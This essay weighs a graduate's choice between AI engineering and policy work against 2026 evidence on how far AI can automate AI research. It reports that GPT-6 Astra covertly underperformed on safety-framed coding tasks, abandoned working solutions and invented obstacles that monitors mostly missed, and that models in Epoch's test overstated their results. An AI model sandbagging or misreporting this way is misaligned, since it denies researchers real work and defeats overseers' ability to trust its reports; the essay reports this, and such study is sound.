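In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a test of whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found. The two main models hadn't seen the human method. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, though they didn't fully solve the task and had already been exposed to the human method.

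*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with a less well-defined task. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 was given the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about controlling a language model's personas, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for computing to write a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

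The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and resembled the authors' early approaches. But the agents gave up on good ideas after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

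A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, except that it used up the $3,000 in just over two days. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test Fable 5, whose abilities in frontier AI research Anthropic had deliberately limited. That restriction may partly explain Fable 5's 2% in Epoch's test.

The sample was only two papers, and the markers knew that AI had written them. Some of the study's designers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, though the team published the reviews so that others could check them. The study also had no human comparison. The original researchers had spent months on their questions, and someone with one year of training would probably have failed in six days too. So the test is evidence that experienced researchers still have better judgement than AI agents, but the graduate wouldn't have that experience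 when she started.

### How much of the work AI leads

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "led" means the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

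This is compatible with the two failed papers, because a person can give an agent a clear task without giving it the whole research question. The estimate comes from Anthropic's reading of its internal records, and any such percentage depends on how someone divides research into tasks. Epoch AI, which developed the scale Anthropic used, has listed more than sixty research tasks and calls the list a first attempt that may be missing some.

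OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents working alone succeed at research tasks. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Some of that increase may come from researchers delegating different tasks.

Success rates also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Engineers who can build such systems are harder to replace than those who monitor training runs, though learning to build them usually takes more than a year.

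AI does best when someone has already set the goal and decided how to score it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a standard exercise in speeding up a small training program. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. By April 2026, a Claude model was making it about 52 times as fast.

In another experiment, Claude agents studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, which is a problem in alignment research. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

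### How long people might keep the judgement

People may not keep these remaining tasks for long. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, rated the suggestions from the best model of November 2025 above the researcher's own choice 51% of the time, and those from the best model of April 2026 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, the 64% doesn't show that the model has better judgement overall. The improvement over five months is more informative, and Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires.

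Some OpenAI researchers also report that AI is contributing more to their ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), researchers who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. One OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead in ideas for much longer.

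OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The company may miss this target, but the date is only about three months after the graduate would finish a year of learning engineering.

### What this does to the choice between engineering and policy

If AI takes over engineering first, the value of the graduate's new skill will fall while she is learning it. The invented cases below show how this would change her break-even median, below which engineering is the better choice.

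| Change in the value of her work | Break-even median at *q* = 0.3 | Break-even median at *q* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither role loses value | 2.9 years | 9.7 years |
| Engineering halves every two years, policy keeps its value | 1.6 years | 2.3 years |
| Engineering halves every two years, policy every four | 3.8 years | 14.4 years |
| Both halve every two years | Engineering at any median | Engineering at any median |

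If policy keeps its value, she has much less reason to become an engineer, particularly at the more ordinary ratio of 0.7. But if policy loses value even half as fast as engineering, the case for engineering is stronger than it was at first. This is because she would start as an engineer after one year, when engineering had lost 29% of its value, but would take six years to become an established policy writer, by which time policy had lost 65%.

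Choosing policy because AI will take over judgement last therefore makes sense only if AI takes well over six years to do so, or if she can start using her own judgement much sooner. These tests are weak evidence about how quickly her policy career would lose value, because none of them measured the judgement that policy work needs, such as knowing which compromise a legislator will accept.

The policy analyst is already doing useful work, so she doesn't face that delay. With a median window of five years, spending a year retraining for engineering is worthwhile if the new job is worth at least 1.15 times her present one. If the value of engineering halves every two years and the value of her present work doesn't fall, the new job has to be worth at least 5.7 times her present one at today's values.

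Engineering skills might become more valuable before they become less so. Someone who directs a dozen AI agents well can get far more done than an engineer could two years ago, and companies are still hiring. OpenAI recorded a 77% rise between January and September in the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment, partly because of new hires.

A middling engineer may not share in that gain. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the company's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. After a year's training, the graduate would be less useful than that engineer. The question was hypothetical, though, and agents are expensive. The median OpenAI researcher's agent use in October came to $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A small safety organisation that can't spend that much might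 still prefer to hire the graduate.

### When AI does worse work on safety

Alignment research may be harder to delegate to a model than other AI research, because the model can do it badly without disclosing it. In August 2026, OpenAI's staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra was abandoning working solutions on safety projects and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One project stalled for days until the researcher switched to another model.

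OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks to test this. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, the two versions of each task had the same technical content. Researchers changed only names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the other. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

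When OpenAI left out the attempts in which Astra openly refused, the gap was still 5 percentage points. It fell to 0.75 points only after OpenAI also left out every attempt in which the model's written reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes Marcus Williams's simple explanation that the model thinks the tasks are sketchy but doesn't want to refuse openly. Some of the tasks did involve work such as training models to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results, but OpenAI couldn't identify the exact cause.

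The earlier model had no such gap, so developers may be able to remove it, and planning a career around this fault would be risky. But as long as models behave this way, safety teams need people who can tell a real obstacle from an invented one, and OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the difference. A supervisor who has never built anything similar would struggle to spot it. Judging AI's research therefore takes some engineering knowledge, even if AI writes nearly all the code.

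### Whether AI helps beginners catch up

AI could also raise the graduate's *q* by helping her most where she is weakest. The best-known evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, and compared workers who had it with workers who didn't yet. The assistant, which suggested replies during chats with customers, raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average and by about 30% among less skilled and less experienced workers. The best workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. New workers also improved more quickly, and after two months with the assistant they did as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

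If AI made the graduate 30% more productive in engineering and no more productive in policy, a *q* of 0.7 would become 0.91 and her break-even median would rise from 9.7 years to about 37. Faster learning could lower the median instead. If AI cut her preparation for both roles to a third, she would wait only 20 months longer for policy than for engineering, instead of five years, and at a *q* of 0.7 her break-even median would fall to 3.2 years. A cut that large is unlikely, because AI can shorten the study but probably can't do much to shorten the years she needs to build a reputation and contacts in policy.

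Customer support is also a poor model for alignment research. Many customers have the same few problems, the company has records of how its best workers solved them, and everyone soon knows whether an answer worked. A safety researcher may spend months on a question without knowing whether it was a good one. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers found many of the same serious flaws as the human experts but listed them among minor complaints, so a beginner reading those reviews might not know which flaw was fatal.

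Programming is closer to the graduate's case. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") describes METR's randomised trial of 16 experienced developers, published in 2025. They took 19% longer on tasks for which they could use AI, yet afterwards believed AI had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are far better than the early-2025 ones they used, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current work. Their misjudgement is still a reason to be careful with people's own estimates. For example, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) says that Anthropic staff reported a twelvefold gain in productivity to METR in 2026. The trial included no beginners, so it can't show whether AI narrows the gap between them and experts.

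Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) does compare them, using about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent from October 2025 to April 2026. It separates knowing how to code from knowing the subject of the task. An accountant who has never used Python may know exactly which rules a program that checks accounts must follow.

| People using the coding agent | Sessions with verified success |
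|---|---|
| Novices in the subject | 15% |
| People with intermediate knowledge or better | 28–33% |
| People outside software jobs, when producing code | 29% |
| People in software jobs, when producing code | 34% |

A software background made little difference, but not knowing the subject roughly halved the success rate. Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels. Experts still got about five times as much written output from each instruction as novices did.

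These figures come from observed sessions, not an experiment. An AI model judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, so some users may have looked like novices partly because their sessions went badly. Anthropic compared similar kinds of task, but it couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards.

If the pattern holds in alignment research, the graduate's mediocre coding matters less than she thinks, and her *q* in engineering is probably somewhat higher than 0.3. Retraining with a year of programming exercises would then mostly improve the skill that AI supplies most easily. She would do better to learn enough about alignment to recognise a badly designed experiment, and enough engineering to check an agent's report. If an intermediate level is enough for useful work, she might need less than a year, though she would still have to convince employers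 that she had reached it.

She can test this before committing. She could choose a recent alignment paper she hasn't read and give an agent the paper's question without the answer. She could then write down what she thinks is wrong with the agent's results before reading how the researchers handled the same problem. If she keeps missing the main flaw after several attempts, AI's skill at engineering won't make up for her poor fit.
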